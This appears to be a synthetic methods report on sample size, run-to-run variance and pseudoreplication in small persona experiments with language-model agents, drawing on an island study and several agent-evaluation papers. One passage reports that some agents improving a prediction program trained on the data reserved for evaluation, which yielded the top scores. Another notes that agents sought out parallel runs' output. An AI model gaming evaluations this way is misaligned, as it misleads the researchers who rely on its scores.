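# Small controlled experiments on language-model agents: sample size, comparable cohorts and confounds in persona studies

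## Agents, runs, seeds and cohorts: what such an experiment consists of

In a persona experiment on language-model agents, a researcher starts several copies of the same agent, gives some of them a text that describes a character (curious and easily bored, for example), and compares their behavior with that of the copies that received no such text. The design resembles a small medical trial, except that the subjects start out identical. Identical copies behave differently from one another even when they receive the same text, so a difference between one copy with the persona and one without it may have nothing to do with the persona.

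Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) ran a comparison of this kind in *Is this machine playing?*. They put agents on a simulated island without a task and recorded what they did for thirty hours. Thirteen agents had a persona file named SOUL.md, and five more were added without the file to check how sensitive the behaviour was to it. The paper is mainly about whether the agents' behaviour counts as play and whether they learn from it, so it would be unfair to read the five as a failed experiment on personas. The comparison still has most of the difficulties of small persona experiments.

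### From language model to agent

A language model is a program that takes a text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which may be a short word, a fragment of a longer word, or a punctuation mark. To produce a reply, the surrounding software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this several hundred times for a reply of a few hundred words.

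Temperature is the setting that controls how much chance enters each draw. The model computes a score z for every token, and the software converts the scores into probabilities with the formula

p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T is the temperature and the sum runs over all tokens j. Take two candidate tokens with scores of 2 and 1. At T = 1 the higher-scoring token comes up 73% of the time, at T = 0.5 it comes up 88% of the time, and at T = 2 only 62%. Close to zero, the software picks the top token practically always. Experimenters cannot always turn this dial. Claude Opus 4.7, the model behind the thirteen agents and the five, ignores temperature and two related settings, according to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models.

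The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator places before the rest of the conversation. It influences every token the model generates, because the model computes each token's probabilities from all the preceding text. A persona prompt is text that tells the model who it is or what it is like. It can be written directly in the system prompt or in a file that the software copies there.

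From here on, "agent" means a language model together with its instructions, its memory and the software that lets it act over many steps. The software gives the model an observation as text, the model writes text that contains a command, and the software carries out the command and returns the result as more text. This cycle then repeats. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so long-running agents usually also have memory files, which are text files that the agent writes and the software later includes in the model's input. The model itself does not change during this process, so anything the agent has learned from last week's work is stored only in its files.

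A run is one agent, or one group of interacting agents, started afresh and left to finish. An arm is one of the conditions the researcher compares, such as "with persona" or "without persona", and a cohort is all the runs in one arm.

### A run on the island

All the agents in the study are named Eko. Each is an ordinary coding assistant (a program such as Claude Code, which lets a language model read and write files and run terminal commands) with three additions. The first is a supervising program that opens every session with the single word "Begin" and, whenever the model stops, sends an automatic message asking it to go on and do whatever it wants. The second is a simulated body that can move, jump, stop, and pick up, place and throw things. The third is a workspace folder that holds the agent's memory in two text files: a log of events, which the agent only adds to, and a collection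 of knowledge and techniques, which it may rewrite.

The island has platforms of different heights, two high points named the Peak and the taller Spire, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The rock produces extra cubes on a hard enough impact, a rule the researchers left for the agents to discover. The world has no score or goal. The agent receives a list of objects with their positions, sizes and colours, but no picture.

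Every hour, the supervising program prompts the agent to update its memory, then five minutes later clears the conversation and restores the island to its original state, keeping only the workspace. Cloos and colleagues introduced this reset because agents that ran for several hours without one became less active and often fell into idling loops. At the start of the next session, the software appends the full persona file, the full knowledge file and a one-line summary of each logged event to the system prompt. A thirty-hour run therefore consists of thirty sessions connected by text files.

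The researchers also blocked each agent's access to the Internet, the simulator's source code and the other runs. They added the last barrier because some agents in early trials came across parallel runs and started interacting with them. Under the definition above, two agents that interact this way count as a single run.

### Two things called "seed"

Papers in this field use "seed" for two different things. One is the random seed, the number that fixes the random draws made when a model picks its next token. The other is the prompt, files and world state with which a run begins. Cloos and colleagues use the word in roughly this second sense when they describe earlier simulated characters as having "seeded identities and memories". This report calls the first a "random seed" and the second a "starting condition", and leaves "seed" on its own undefined.

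The distinction affects what a sample size means. If the ten seeds reported in a paper are random seeds, the experiment repeats one starting condition ten times and shows how much outcomes vary by chance alone. Ten starting conditions with one run each mix that variation with differences between the conditions, and no later analysis can separate the two. The thirteen Eko agents are repetitions of one starting condition. They began with the same island, files and system prompt, apart from an access code that the software generates for each run.

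A shared random seed does not make a run with a persona and a run without one comparable step by step. The software draws a number between 0 and 1 and, in the earlier example with two tokens, picks the first token if the number is below that token's probability. If the persona raises this probability from 73% to 88%, a draw of 0.80 yields the second token without the persona and the first token with it. The two runs then continue from different texts, so the same later draws are compared with different probabilities. Zhang (2026), in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, a review of how researchers evaluate additions to agents, treats a shared seed as one way of pairing runs, which the researcher has to describe and which does not ensure that the paired runs resemble each other. Zhang also points out that the environment and the servers that run the model introduce chance, which a random seed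 for token choice does not control.

### The causal question

Let Y be a number that summarises one run, for instance how many distinct activities an agent took up in thirty hours. Since Y varies between runs with the same starting condition, an arm has a whole distribution of possible outcomes. The effect of the persona is a difference between the averages of two such distributions:

effect = E[Y with the persona] − E[Y without the persona]

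Here E is the average over all possible runs, of which the experimenter sees a few. The model, the software and the task stay the same on both sides. Zhang gives this definition for tools and skills (reusable instructions that a user adds to an agent), and it applies unchanged to personas. Zhang's version also averages over a population of tasks. The Eko study has one island, so it can only measure an effect on that island, and the effect might differ in another world.

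According to *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026), which deals with language models as stand-ins for human test subjects, the distribution of a model's output depends on the model, the prompt, the sampling settings and the inputs. An agent's output also depends on the surrounding software and the world it acts in. A persona experiment varies one part of the prompt and has to hold everything else constant. To do this, Cloos and colleagues pinned the version of each coding assistant (Claude Code 2.1.116, for example) and the exact identifier of each model. A pinned model may still become unavailable. Anthropic's *Release notes* announced on 30 September 2026 that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which powers one of the study's cohorts, would leave the company's API on 30 November, after which researchers could not use that API to enlarge the cohort.

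Researchers have to make some decisions before averaging. Zhang borrows a list of them from a guideline for clinical trials, which requires investigators to state the population, the treatment, the outcome, the summary figure, and how they handle events that interrupt the treatment. In the Eko runs, for example, the model providers were unavailable for a few short intervals, and Cloos and colleagues counted those intervals as part of the thirty hours. The average over runs with outages included is a different quantity from the average over uninterrupted runs, and the difference would be noticeable if outages fell mostly in one arm.

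### Why one run per arm cannot answer it

Suppose a researcher can pay for only two runs, one with SOUL.md and one without. The difference between the two outcomes is the effect of the persona plus the luck of the first run minus the luck of the second. Zhang describes a single run as unbiased but very imprecise, meaning that the average over many runs would be right but any one run could be far off. If outcomes within each arm have a standard deviation of s, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 1.4 s. One run per arm also gives no estimate of s, so the researcher cannot tell whether the observed difference is large compared with luck.

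Of the thirteen agents with identical starting conditions, eight reached the top of the Spire and five never did. For two of the thirteen chosen at random, the chance that only one reached the top is 80 in 156, or 51% (the writer's own calculation from the published counts). A researcher who had labelled one of the two "with persona" and the other "without" would therefore have found a striking difference about half the time, even though both agents had the same instructions. The successful agents first reached the top anywhere from the second hour to the thirtieth, so a shorter experiment would have split the same agents differently.

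A single agent could also mislead because of a mistaken belief. Agent 12 never climbed onto a raised platform. Early on, it recorded as a verified fact that jumping barely lifts the body off the ground, and it later advised its future self not to bother climbing. It spent most of its thirty hours laying out pictures on the ground, including a butterfly, a sailboat and a clock. According to the project's replay page, *Is this Machine Playing?*, another agent formed a false belief about placing blocks that cut its tower count by an order of magnitude. If either agent had been the only run in its arm, its mistake would have looked like an effect of the persona.

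Results also vary between runs in experiments other than the island. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found that a programming agent's score on a standard test shifted by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which single run was used. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, one of three runs of the same model on the same task earned no points.

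Simulation lets a researcher put the same respondent through both conditions of an experiment, so the two arms need not differ in age, health or anything else at the outset. A doctor, by contrast, can never observe the same patient both treated and untreated. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025), which uses a model to simulate survey respondents, argues that simulation therefore escapes this basic predicament of causal inference, but the advantage does not extend to the outcome. Each condition still yields one draw from a distribution, and the difference between two draws is not the same as the difference between two averages. A researcher can estimate those averages by asking a survey question a thousand times, but repeating a thirty-hour run that often is much harder.

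### The arms of the Eko study

Cloos and colleagues put the cost of model use for all the paper's runs at about $8,000. The runs consist of the cohorts described below, which total about 1,100 hours on the island, and about 220 one-hour skill tests. Spread evenly over those hours, the cost is about $180 for a thirty-hour run, though this is the writer's own calculation and a rough one, because the models differ in price. Costs of this size are one reason cohorts in this kind of research tend to be small.

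| Arm | Runs | Hours per run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, with SOUL.md | 13 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, without SOUL.md and with a reduced system prompt | 5 | 30 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex, with SOUL.md | 5 | 30 |
| Kimi K2.6 in Kimi Code, with SOUL.md | 5 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13 | 10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 10 |

OpenAI makes GPT-5.5 and the coding assistant Codex, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI makes Kimi K2.6 and Kimi Code. Anthropic makes Opus and the smaller models Sonnet and Haiku. For the playfulness scores, the Opus runs were cut to their first ten hours so that all three Anthropic models were scored over the same length of time.

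SOUL.md is about a page long and uses a format taken from OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework. It begins by telling the agent that it is not a chatbot and adds, "You're becoming someone." According to the file, the agent was born in the world it lives in, is naturally curious, gets bored easily, and loves exploring and learning new things. It hates acting blindly, so it always wants to observe its surroundings. It has strong opinions and is told to stop hedging. It should be clear, direct and human, and it may use humour if it comes naturally and swear "when it lands". The last passage explains that the agent wakes up fresh each session and that its files are its memory, which it should read and update.

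The system prompt in the main arm adds framing and instructions of its own. It names the agent Eko, describes it as a being living in its world, and presents the workspace files as its own to develop. It instructs the agent to embody the persona in SOUL.md, explains the two memory files, and recommends occasionally stepping back to revise them. It mentions the automatic message that arrives when the agent stops, and suggests that the agent carry on with whatever it wants to do.

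### What the ablation changed, and what the authors saw

An ablation removes a component from a system to find out what depended on it. Cloos and colleagues describe theirs in Appendix C.4 as a test of how much of the behaviour comes from the persona and how much from the model and the world. They removed SOUL.md and, in the same five runs, also replaced the long system prompt with a very short one. The short prompt contains the workspace's location, a statement that the workspace persists across sessions, and, at the end, a command and a web address, evidently for fetching the description of the world's controls. It omits the name Eko and any mention of a being that lives in its world.

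The five agents in this arm still had both memory files, including the instructions at the top of each, and the knowledge file's instructions are longer than SOUL.md. The world and all other settings were the same as in the main runs, so the supervising program still urged the agents to do whatever they wanted. "Without persona" here means only without that particular character description, and the agents kept whatever character the model has by default.

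To compare the arms, Claude Opus 4.7 read each agent's final memory files and marked which of twenty activities and techniques the agent had recorded, such as building towers, drawing spirals, bowling and juggling. The paper compares the chart for the five agents with the chart for the thirteen and reports, "we do not observe a clear difference in the range of activities". The appendix gives no statistical test and no estimate of how large a difference could have gone unnoticed. The finding also covers only the range of activities. An agent that bowled once gets the same mark as one that bowled for ten hours, so a persona could change how agents divide their time without changing the chart.

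The contrast was much larger when the model changed but SOUL.md and the full system prompt stayed the same. The agents with GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 took up far fewer activities. Only one of the five Codex agents reported building a tower, none of the Kimi agents reported laying a pattern on the ground, and only one of the ten agents reported reaching the Spire. Together, the two results suggest that the model matters more than the persona file on this island. This evidence is limited because the coding assistant changed along with the model, and each of the three smaller cohorts had only five runs.

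How much we can conclude from the sentence in Appendix C.4 depends on four questions. Should we count the eighteen runs, the 540 hourly sessions in those runs, or the far more numerous entries in the agents' memory files as independent observations? Are there enough observations, with only five runs in one cohort, to distinguish no difference from a difference too small for this many runs to show? Are the two cohorts comparable, or did they differ in something besides the instructions that could hide or produce an effect? And what exactly did the researchers change, given that they removed the persona file and most of the system prompt together?

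## Why identical agents behave differently

To answer any of these questions, a researcher needs to know how much runs differ when the researcher changes nothing between them. These differences come from random token sampling, variation in the servers' arithmetic and unannounced changes by the provider. They can grow during a run because each step builds on earlier ones and an agent with a memory carries its early conclusions forward.

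### Random choice of tokens

Two copies of an agent rarely write the same text for long. Suppose one token has a 95% probability at every step and one other token has the remaining 5%. Two runs then pick the same token 90.5% of the time, and the chance that they still agree after fifty tokens, about two sentences, is below 1% (the writer's calculation).

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how early repeated runs of the same agent diverge. They combined three openly available models with two scaffolds (the software around the model) and gave each of the six resulting agents 500 tasks from SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark in which an agent repairs a reported fault in a real program and automated tests check the repair. Each agent attempted every task ten times at the temperature its model's developers suggest and ten times at temperature zero, for 60,000 attempts in total. For DeepSWE-preview,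 a model trained for programming, two runs at temperature 1 had typically diverged by the fifth token.

### Numerical differences at temperature zero

Identical prompts often produce different texts even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the token with the highest score. This happens because computers round the results of their calculations, and the order of the calculations affects the rounding. A machine that keeps four digits computes 1000 + 0.4 as 1000, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 1000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 1001. A language-model server processes requests from many users in batches, and the batch size and the hardware can both change the order of the additions. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can reverse the ranking of two tokens with nearly equal scores, and the two runs then continue from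 different texts.

In the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, temperature zero delayed the first difference between runs but did not prevent it. The typical position of that difference moved from token 5 to token 56 for DeepSWE-preview and from token 9 to token 32 for Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model. None of the six agents had a smaller standard deviation in its scores at temperature zero, and for Qwen3-32B in the simpler scaffold it rose from 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points. With ten runs per setting, a rise of that size could be due to chance, but chance less easily explains the lack of a decrease in all six agents.

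Setting the temperature to zero also changes the agent's average behaviour. In the simpler scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at zero. A researcher who chooses zero to remove noise may therefore change how the agent behaves and still have about as much noise. The island study could not have used temperature zero, because researchers cannot set the temperature of Opus 4.7.

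### Early choices that compound

A trivial difference between two runs can decide the outcome. In one pair of runs, Qwen3-32B, at temperature zero, had to add a feature to Django, a popular toolkit for building websites. Both runs produced the same 93 tokens of reasoning before one planned to search for the relevant code and the other planned to check Django's source code. The first run searched a single file and later inserted the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched a whole directory, examined the code more carefully and solved the task.

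However, different words can lead to the same actions, so the position of the first differing token is weak evidence about behaviour. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) compared actions directly. Six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, attempted each of 19 office tasks ten times at temperature 1. The tools, such as a calendar and an email search, were simulations that always returned the same result for the same request, so they added no variation of their own.

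Yagubyan used two measures of similarity between runs, each ranging from 0 to 1. The first compares the order of the tools. It divides the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other by the length of the longer sequence, then subtracts the result from 1. If one run searches the email, looks up a contact and creates an appointment, and another skips the contact lookup, the similarity is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. The second compares the details the agent gave to each tool. It divides the number of details the runs share by the number of distinct details across the two runs. Two appointments with the same date and time but different titles share two of four distinct details and score 0.5.

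Agreement between runs averaged 0.87 for the order of the tools and 0.69 for the details. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because a step where two runs use different tools also counts as zero agreement on details. The final replies matched word for word in fewer than 5% of comparisons. Variation in the details seemed mostly harmless, but variation in the order was associated with failure. Task-and-model combinations with steadier sequences succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 61% for the others.

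Yagubyan also found that 60% of first differences between runs occurred in the first two steps. This is limited evidence for early divergence, since even the tasks classed as hard took only about three tool calls on average. The comparison between clear and vague tasks is more useful. Agreement on the order of the tools fell from 0.89 for clear tasks to 0.79 for deliberately vague ones, such as help with preparing for tomorrow's meetings, and agreement on the details fell from 0.72 to 0.52. Only four tasks were vague, but an agent on an island with no task has even more freedom than an agent with a vague one.

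Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer runs to diverge more, for the reason the Django example illustrates, but they did not test this. Their experiment also left out memory that outlasts the conversation, which most long-running agents have.

### Notes that preserve a habit or a mistake

On the island, the knowledge file goes back into the prompt every hour, so a conclusion from the first hour can influence the remaining twenty-nine. To test this influence, Cloos and colleagues took an agent that had finished its thirty hours, deleted every mention of one piece of knowledge from its files, and compared the edited copy with the intact one over five one-hour runs on each of several set goals.

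Agent 2's notes included the fact that throwing the rock hard produces extra cubes. Without that note, the average number of five-block towers it built in an hour fell from six to two, while its results on the other goals stayed about the same. After agent 1 lost its note on throwing objects in mid-jump, the time it needed to land a block on the Spire rose from 60 seconds to 19 minutes. Agent 7 built taller towers after losing a false note that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them.

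Notes can also make identical agents behave differently. Cloos and colleagues gave the same goals to the thirteen experienced agents and to thirteen new ones with empty memory files. The experienced agents did better on most goals, but they also varied more in how many five-block towers they built. The best experienced agent built 16 and the best newcomer 6, but five of the experienced agents built no more than two. When the goal was a single tall tower, two experienced agents stopped at four blocks, which was lower than any newcomer's tower. Both groups used the same model and software, so they differed systematically only in the contents of their memory files.

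### Changes on the provider's side

Most researchers access models over the Internet, through a provider that can change its servers at any time. They can fix the agent software version and the model name, but the provider decides which build of the model answers a request, on which hardware and with which default settings. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) point out that the variation they report between runs includes the effects of any changes on the provider's side, which they did not measure. All the models in the island study also ran on providers' servers, so the pinned versions reduce this risk but do not remove it.

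A change of this kind adds only noise when it affects both arms equally, but if one arm runs a month after the other, the change may look like an effect of the persona.

### How large the spread is

Bjarnason and colleagues tested twelve combinations of model, scaffold and temperature, and the standard deviation of a combination's score ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points, with a median of 1.5. They used these values to calculate how many runs per agent a researcher needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. Each cell of the table gives three numbers of runs, one for each significance threshold. The thresholds require that chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 5%, 1% or 0.1% of the time.

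| Real improvement (percentage points) | Standard deviation 0.7 | Standard deviation 1.5 | Standard deviation 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 / 12 / 17 | 36 / 53 / 77 | 51 / 76 / 111 |
| 2 | 2 / 3 / 5 | 9 / 14 / 20 | 13 / 19 / 28 |
| 5 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 2 / 3 / 4 | 3 / 4 / 5 |
| 10 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 / 2 |

Each "run" in the small numbers at the bottom of the table is a pass through all 500 tasks, which would be 500 runs in the sense used here. Averaging over so many tasks cancels most of the luck in any one of them. Results on single tasks vary much more. DeepSWE-preview in the more elaborate scaffold solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% in all five. So for 37% of the tasks, five identical attempts included both successes and failures (the writer's own calculation from these figures). The entries of 1 also require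 the researcher to know the standard deviation already, which can't be estimated from a single run.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka studied a single task, which is closer to the situation on the island. An agent had to improve a working program that predicts which flights will leave late. The score was the chance that the finished program ranks a late flight above a punctual one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The original program scored 0.715. They tested each of three agents with two models and ran each of the six combinations 52 times.

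Scores from identical runs of one pairing had a typical standard deviation of 0.0107, while the average scores of the best and worst pairings differed by only 0.0095. With three runs per pairing, the weaker one came out ahead in 28% to 44% of comparisons. Telling the agents apart reliably would have required roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. Nearly all of this variation came from the agents, since retraining a finished program from scratch changed its score by only about 0.0002.

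This noise can also hide a real difference. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka switched the same agents to a larger model, the average score rose by 0.0091, far more than chance could explain with so many runs. Yet if they had compared only one run on each model, the smaller model would have scored higher 28% of the time.

Runs with identical setups sometimes differed in what the agent did as well as in how it scored. In 10 of the 312 runs, the agent's program broke the rules on data, for example by training on the file reserved for evaluation, and these ten included the seven highest scores. A researcher who ran a pairing only once and got one of these top-scoring runs would have reported an outstanding agent.

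### Identical analysts with opposite answers

Agents can also reach opposite conclusions without making a mistake. In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude Code agents the same ten years of trading data on SPY, a fund that tracks the American stock index S&P 500. Each agent chose its own methods to estimate how six properties of the market had changed. The agents worked in isolation because in trial runs some had looked at each other's output, as the early agents on the island did.

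When 150 agents were asked whether daily trading volume had changed, 90 measured it in dollars and found growth of about 6% a year, while the other 60 counted shares and found a decline of nearly 5% a year. Both answers are correct, because the price of a share roughly doubled over the period. Among agents that chose the same measure, the middle half of the estimates lay within 0.25 percentage points of one another, so almost all the disagreement came from a single early decision that the instructions had left open. All 150 agents found a decline in the gap between buying and selling prices, which the instructions defined exactly.

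The 150 agents were not all identical, though, since 100 used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 used Claude Opus 4.6. A follow-up paper, *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026), attributes much of the disagreement to differences between models. That explanation fits the market efficiency question, where 87% of the Sonnet agents chose one type of measure and every Opus agent chose another. It does not fit the trading volume question, where model choice explained less than 9% of the variation in the first paper's analysis. The Sonnet agents alone split 50 to 50 on the direction of the trend, so two of them picked at random would disagree about half the time (the writer's own calculation).

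The spread in behavior also depends on the model, so researchers cannot assume that variation measured with one model applies to another. When Gao and Xiao repeated the first stage with 35 agents based on OpenAI's Codex, 34 counted shares.

The spread of results among identical agents can change even when they all read the same additional text. In the last stage of the original experiment, Gao and Xiao showed every agent the five best-rated reports and let it revise its own. For estimates of how strongly trades move prices, the range of the middle half shrank from 10.3 to 2.1 percentage points, as nearly all agents adopted the measure that most of those reports used. For market efficiency, it grew from 2.4 to 5.7 points because the reports introduced a method that the agents then applied in different ways. Every agent in an arm also reads the same persona file, which could make the agents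 more or less alike without changing their average.

### Agent 12 as the only run in its arm

To get onto a platform on the island, an agent has to jump and then give the move command while still in the air. Twelve of the thirteen agents recorded this technique. Agent 12 instead noted, wrongly, that a jump is about two centimetres high. The note was labelled "verified", defined in the knowledge file's instructions as "tested, trust it". Cloos and colleagues report that agent 12 did not reach a platform in the later tests with set goals either.

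Agent 12 stayed on the ground for thirty hours making pictures, while one of the other twelve agents climbed. Both had the same SOUL.md file, and the difference goes back to a wrong note about jumping. If the experiment had compared only these two runs, and only agent 12 had been given SOUL.md, the file would have offered an easy explanation. It tells the agent that it hates acting blindly, and such a character might well avoid heights. If only the other agent had been given the file, the same behavior would have supported the opposite explanation, that an agent without a curious persona doesn't bother to explore the platforms.

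Only the other twelve runs show that the habit belonged to agent 12 alone. Agent 12 behaved so consistently that the habit looked like a fixed trait. A longer recording would not have exposed the error and would probably have strengthened that impression. Even a larger arm gives limited protection. Five agents drawn at random from the thirteen would include agent 12 in 38% of cases, and one in five members of that cohort would then appear unable to climb (the writer's own calculation).

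Researchers running persona experiments should measure the spread among identical runs before interpreting any difference between arms. They have to do this with the experiment's own model, software and world, and separately in each arm, since the persona may change the spread too. On the island, a difference between arms in how many agents reach the Spire means little until researchers compare it with the eight-to-five split among agents with the same instructions.

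## What counts as one independent observation

Before measuring the spread among runs, a researcher has to decide what counts as one observation. The 18 island runs contain 540 hourly sessions and many more memory entries. A larger count makes the evidence look stronger in a statistical test, so a difference that looks ordinary across 18 runs can look overwhelming across 540 sessions, even though the researchers started no additional agents.

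### Leaf bags on a lake bottom

Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, illustrates the problem with an experiment on maple leaves. A researcher wants to know whether the leaves decompose faster under one metre of water than under ten, so she sinks eight bags of them at one spot at each depth and checks after a month how much has decomposed. A test on the sixteen bags may find a clear difference between the two spots, but two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much. To learn about depth, she needs several spots at each depth. Each spot then counts as one observation, and its bags serve only to measure it.

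Hurlbert used the term pseudoreplication for testing for a treatment effect when only one unit received each treatment, however many samples came from that unit, or when the units were not independent. He found it in 27% of 176 ecological experiments published since 1960, and in 48% of those that used statistical tests. The error is using a test that doesn't suit the design, so a researcher who only describes the units does not commit it.

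*Dragging Statistical Malpractice into the Sunshine* (Hurlbert, 1993) lists three common forms of pseudoreplication: simple, temporal and sacrificial. The leaf bags are an example of the simple form, which has one unit per treatment. In the temporal form, the researcher measures the same unit repeatedly over time and counts each measurement as a new unit. In the sacrificial form, each treatment has several independent units, but the researcher pools their measurements and loses the information about how the units differ.

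For agents, the independent unit is the smallest thing a researcher separately starts and assigns to an arm. In the island experiment, that is the run. Cloos and colleagues gave or withheld SOUL.md for a whole run, and each hourly session began with the files the previous session had left. Counting sessions as observations would therefore be temporal pseudoreplication. Cloos and colleagues avoid this in their chart of how many activities the agents had taken up, because the spread it shows is the standard deviation across agents.

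### What extra measurements are worth

Repeated measurements of one unit still carry some information, and the intraclass correlation (ICC) determines how much. It is the share of the total variance that lies between units:

ICC = between-unit variance / (between-unit variance + within-unit variance)

If a researcher averages m measurements of one unit, the differences within the unit partly cancel, but the difference between this unit and the others remains. The variance of the average is

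(total variance / m) × [1 + (m − 1) × ICC]

If the m measurements were independent, the variance of their mean would be the total variance divided by m. The factor in square brackets is the design effect, and dividing the number of measurements by it gives the effective sample size. The table applies the formula to the 540 island sessions, with m = 30 and illustrative ICC values (the writer's own calculation).

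| ICC | Design effect | Effective number of sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 540 |
| 0.05 | 2.45 | 220 |
| 0.1 | 3.9 | 138 |
| 0.3 | 9.7 | 56 |
| 1 | 30 | 18 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces the effective sample size to about a quarter of the apparent one. Longer runs help only up to a point, because the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of runs divided by the ICC. For some outcomes, the correlation within a run must be high. Agent 12, for example, never stood on a platform in any of its thirty hours, so the sessions after the first few added almost no information about that outcome. The formula also assumes that all sessions in a run are equally similar, but neighbouring hours are probably more alike than distant ones.

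Neuroscientists face the same problem with cells from the same animal. *Sounding the alarm on pseudoreplication*, an interview in The Transmitter with Peter Kind and Constantinos Eleftheriou of the University of Edinburgh, gives an example with two groups of three mice and six cells from each mouse. A test that treats each cell as an independent observation can give a p-value of 0.05 when the correct value is 0.33. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. An intraclass correlation (ICC) of about one half would account for the gap between the two p-values, by this writer's rough calculation. More than half of the mouse studies that Kind, Eleftheriou and their colleagues reviewed had at least one figure with this error.

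Farrar's glossary entry *Pseudoreplication* describes two remedies. Researchers can average each unit's measurements and compare the averages, or fit a mixed-effects model, which estimates variation between and within units separately. Farrar notes that averaging loses information and statistical power. The loss is small when all runs have the same number of sessions and the question is whether the arms differ on average. Neither method adds runs, and five runs give only a crude estimate of the ICC, so counting runs is safer than dividing 540 by an estimated design effect.

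### Clones that talk to each other

Agents with separate prompts and memories may still not be independent if they interact. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, tested how interaction changes copies of the same model. In each run, eight Qwen3-122B agents with the same system prompt and sampling settings acted as a committee that had to divide a budget among five areas. The committee allocated $10 million in community grants in the Greenfield scenario, and $5 million to prepare a manufacturing and technology company for AI in the Riverton scenario.

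In the main condition, four of the agents received one private brief and four received another. For example, one Greenfield brief emphasised education, and the other emphasised wellbeing and green space. The agents then talked for 30 rounds. In each round, every agent had a six-turn conversation with a partner who had the same brief. A control group received the same briefs but did not talk. Other runs had no briefs, some with conversation and some without.

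A further control used solo runs to test whether talking mattered or only the amount of text the agents produced. Each agent had the same briefs and the same kind of memory as in the conversations, but wrote three private texts about the budget each round. The number of model calls was also the same.

Before and after these rounds, every agent filled in the BFI-10, a ten-question personality test unrelated to budgets. It measures five traits, including extraversion, on a scale from 1 to 5. Zheng and colleagues defined "drift" as the sum of the absolute changes in the five traits, which can range from 0 to 20. They averaged drift over the eight agents, so each run contributed a single number.

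| Briefs | Activity between the two tests | Runs per scenario | Drift, Greenfield | Drift, Riverton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two different briefs | 30 rounds of conversation | 8 | 1.68 | 1.63 |
| Two different briefs | 30 rounds of solo writing | 5 | 1.45 | 1.43 |
| Two different briefs | None | 5 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| None | 30 rounds of conversation | 5 | 2.41 | 1.36 |
| None | None | 3 | 1.19 | 0.98 |

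The last two rows are derived from the published differences between conditions. Even agents that did nothing between the tests changed their answers, because the answers were sampled at temperature 0.7.

With the briefs held constant, conversation raised drift by 0.917 in Greenfield and 0.912 in Riverton, or about 0.18 points per trait. To check whether chance could explain this, Zheng and colleagues used a permutation test, which reassigns the labels "conversation" and "no conversation" to the thirteen runs in every possible way and calculates how often the difference is at least as large as the observed one. The p-values were 0.0008 and 0.0039. The difference remained when they repeated the questionnaire at temperature zero.

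Solo writing produced about three quarters of the increase that conversation did (the writer's own calculation). The gap between them was 0.230 in Greenfield (p = 0.143) and 0.200 in Riverton (p = 0.392), so chance could explain it. The study shows that 30 rounds of activity change an agent's answers, but it does not show that a partner is necessary. The solo result is more relevant to the Eko agents because they spent their thirty hours alone.

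Drift is also different from dependence. If conversation moved every agent in every run by the same amount, drift would rise, but agents from the same run would be no more alike than agents from different runs. The ICC measures that likeness. For drift, it was −0.079 and 0.034 in the runs with conversation, and 0.129 and 0.043 in the runs with briefs but no conversation. Zheng and colleagues warn that treating the agents as independent would overstate the sample by a factor of up to 1.91. That figure comes from the ICC of 0.129, which was measured in agents that never interacted. With only five runs, chance could produce such a value (p is about 0.09 in the writer's own calculation).

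The agents' wording gives better evidence of dependence. In Greenfield, Zheng and colleagues compared word overlap between agents within each group of four with overlap across the two groups. The gap between the two grew from 0.059 to 0.087 between rounds 5 and 30 of the conversations, while in the solo runs it stayed at about 0.025. Part of this may be vocabulary picked up in conversation. The researchers also added the analysis afterwards.

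The run is still the right unit when agents interact. A chance remark in one conversation can affect everyone who later hears of it, and a low ICC estimated from eight runs on one questionnaire cannot rule that out for other outcomes. In an exploratory check from the study, with three runs on each side and a simpler form of memory, counting agents gave a p-value of 0.00000006 in Greenfield, while counting runs gave 0.10. The main comparison holds under both methods, which fits Eleftheriou's point in the interview that pseudoreplication does not necessarily make a result false.

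Zheng and colleagues chose the personality test as their main outcome without preregistering it. A measure of conformity changed in Riverton but not in Greenfield. The effect also varied between models. It was large for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, but for GPT-4.1-mini it was only 0.112 in one scenario and 0.003 in the other, with eight runs compared with five in both cases. An earlier comparison for another DeepSeek model may have mixed two model versions.

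### Many agents in a few worlds

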